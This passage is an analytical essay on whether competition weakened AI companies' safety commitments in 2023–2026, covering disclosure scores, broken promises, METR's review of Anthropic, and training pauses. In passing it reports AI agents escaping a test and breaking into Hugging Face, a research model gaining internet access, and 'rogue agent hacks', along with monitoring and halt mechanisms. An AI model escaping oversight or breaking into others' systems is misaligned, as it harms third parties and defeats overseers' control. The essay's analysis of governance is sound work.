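The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of its developer's safeguards, so the promise to protect weights is one of the more important on the list.

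These scores measure disclosure, which is only part of keeping a promise. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have some good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A company can also publish an impressive account of controls that don't work well. OpenAI got the highest score a year before its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

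The study also cannot show that competition caused the low scores. That would require evidence that the same companies did worse as competition intensified, or that companies under less competitive pressure did better. Some commitments were also so vague that a company could reasonably believe it had kept them by doing very little.

The wording of the July 2023 commitments also limited the companies' duties, because it covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. If the best existing model scored 100 and a company improved its own from 80 to 90, the new model would not be covered. Companies that were behind therefore had the fewest duties, although they may have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, which would have covered the model in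 this example.

The companies also did poorly on a more general scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institute grades companies against its own idea of good practice, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke a commitment.

### Promises that companies may have broken

There are fewer clear cases of broken promises than of rewritten ones. In one of the clearest, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to this amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Companies use computing power to compete,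 so we would expect competition to weaken this kind of promise.

Google's case is more debatable. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had tested its models. It had published the details some weeks after the release, which is a serious delay if the point of publishing is to let outsiders object before millions of people use a model.

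Anthropic has admitted to some small failures. According to its policy page, it disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic 2026). These omissions could have made a model look less capable than it was, though Anthropic thought the risk was low. It then extended the three-month interval it had missed to six months. The delay hardly mattered, but the episode shows how a company can respond to a missed commitment by weakening it. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is a good reason for the change and has no obvious connection to its rivals.

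According to the New York Times, OpenAI set aside internal warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. It is harder to say whether this broke a safety commitment. Companies get many internal warnings and can't act on all of them, so ignoring one doesn't necessarily break a promise. It would if the warning concerned a safeguard that OpenAI's framework already required. OpenAI may have set the warnings aside because it was in a hurry for commercial reasons, or because it misjudged the danger.

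### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's new risk reports are supposed to make up for some of what it gave up in February, so their quality matters a lot. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that any harm from known misbehaviour should be small, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the catastrophes it considers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a review of this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring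 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic kept its promise to work towards outside review by letting a critical reviewer see private material and publish unflattering conclusions. It seems to have done so before its policy strictly required it. But the result was troubling. If the models were safe mostly because they were weak, they will get less safe as they improve, and by November Anthropic expected its models to start speeding up research dramatically. After a poor review at that point, the old policy would have required a developer without adequate safeguards to stop, while the new one mostly requires Anthropic to explain itself.

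### Pauses and delays in 2026

If competition always won, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have stopped anything in 2026. Both did.

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a critically dangerous model until it had specified suitable safeguards, so the company appears to have kept a promise that put it at a disadvantage.

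OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then added new monitoring that raises its computing costs by about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The monitoring is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This promise is much more useful than most in the frameworks because it specifies who must act and when.

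The company soon had to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

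In August, Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the sort of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Two weeks later, it disclosed a pause of its own. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the company had halted training on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January to give itself time to protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety work, including several senior leaders from the teams that make models more capable (Constantin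 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. If it finished such a model every ten weeks, its researchers would spend two of those weeks working with an older model. The immediate effect would be modest, but if AI is speeding up research, the delays could add up over several generations of models.

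These sacrifices don't offset the February change. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that Anthropic argued in June that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Five months later, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay alone. Its argument and its decision are compatible if a company can withstand a short delay but not a long one. This makes it more important that neither company has promised a long delay.

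OpenAI may also have paused out of self-interest. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly a new law. Continuing as before might have hurt OpenAI more than losing two weeks of training. The pause is still evidence against the claim that competition overrides everything else, because OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic at the time, and we would most expect a developer that is behind to take risks.

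### How much of this competition explains

The companies' explanations are not proof of their motives, but they do help to sort the changes:

| Change | Reason the company gave | Did it cite rivals? | Another likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens evaluation intervals, 2024 | Rushed tests | No | Staff time |
| Google DeepMind makes its safeguards conditional, 2025 | One company's safeguards do little alone | Yes | Cost of the safeguards |
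| OpenAI adds its adjustment clause, 2025 | Rivals' releases could change the overall risk | Yes | Pressure to release sooner |
| Anthropic drops the pause, February 2026 | Careless rivals, unclear tests, weak regulation | Yes | More capable models made the promise costlier |
| OpenAI pauses and tightens its rules, August to November 2026 | The break-in, and more capable models | No | Lawsuits and public anger |
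| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Time for security and alignment | No, except to note the cost | Its lead, and its campaign for a federal law |

The changes that companies blame on rivals all weaken what a company must do when its competitors do less, while those they attribute to incidents or more capable models mostly strengthen their commitments. A company might blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway, to make a commercial choice sound like a matter of principle. That seems less likely for Anthropic, because blaming competition undermines its claim to be the company that would resist the pressure.

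Growing capability gives companies reasons both for caution and for weakening their safety commitments. It gave OpenAI a reason to stop work on Astra. It also brought Anthropic close to having to act on a promise that would have been very hard to keep, but that had required little of the company in 2023, when the dangerous models were several generations away.

Competition has strengthened some commitments too. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but the companies do compete fiercely for researchers, many of whom care about safety. Competition for staff works best on practices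 that recruits can see and that companies can adopt without giving up too much, and it is much less likely to lead a rival to stop training for a year.

Competition has clearly weakened the companies' written promises to hold back even if their rivals don't, and it probably contributed to OpenAI's failure to provide the promised computing power. But it did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from making costly pauses once the danger was obvious, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. The most worrying case is a model whose danger isn't obvious, developed in a close race by a company that would be badly hurt by losing. A firm promise made in advance would matter most in that case, but it is the promise the companies have been least willing to keep in their written policies.

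If Congress passed a binding safety rule for all relevant AI developers, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could cite a careless American rival as its reason for doing less. In its February policy, Anthropic said that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to oversee every relevant developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the companies to act together and for government measures that change their incentives.
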